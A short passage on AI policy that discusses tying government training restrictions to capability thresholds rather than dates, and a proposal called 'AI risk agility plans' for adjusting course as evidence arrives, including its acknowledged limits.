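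Governments have the most power to gain time, but they usually act slowly and find it hard to ask voters for the same sacrifice twice. A wrong forecast does less harm if they tie restrictions to what AI can do instead of to a date. A law that restricts training only after models pass a certain level of capability imposes little burden before then, and legislators don't have to agree on when that will happen. Amodei's principle on pacing and Pachocki's thresholds both have this advantage. But such a law works only if officials can measure capability well enough to notice in time when models pass that level, and have already prepared the means to enforce it.

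*AI risk agility plans*, a proposal for changing course as evidence arrives, acknowledges that such a plan may not have time to help much if timelines are short. It also acknowledges that, to somebody who already thinks a pause is necessary, a plan to act later could become an excuse for delay.
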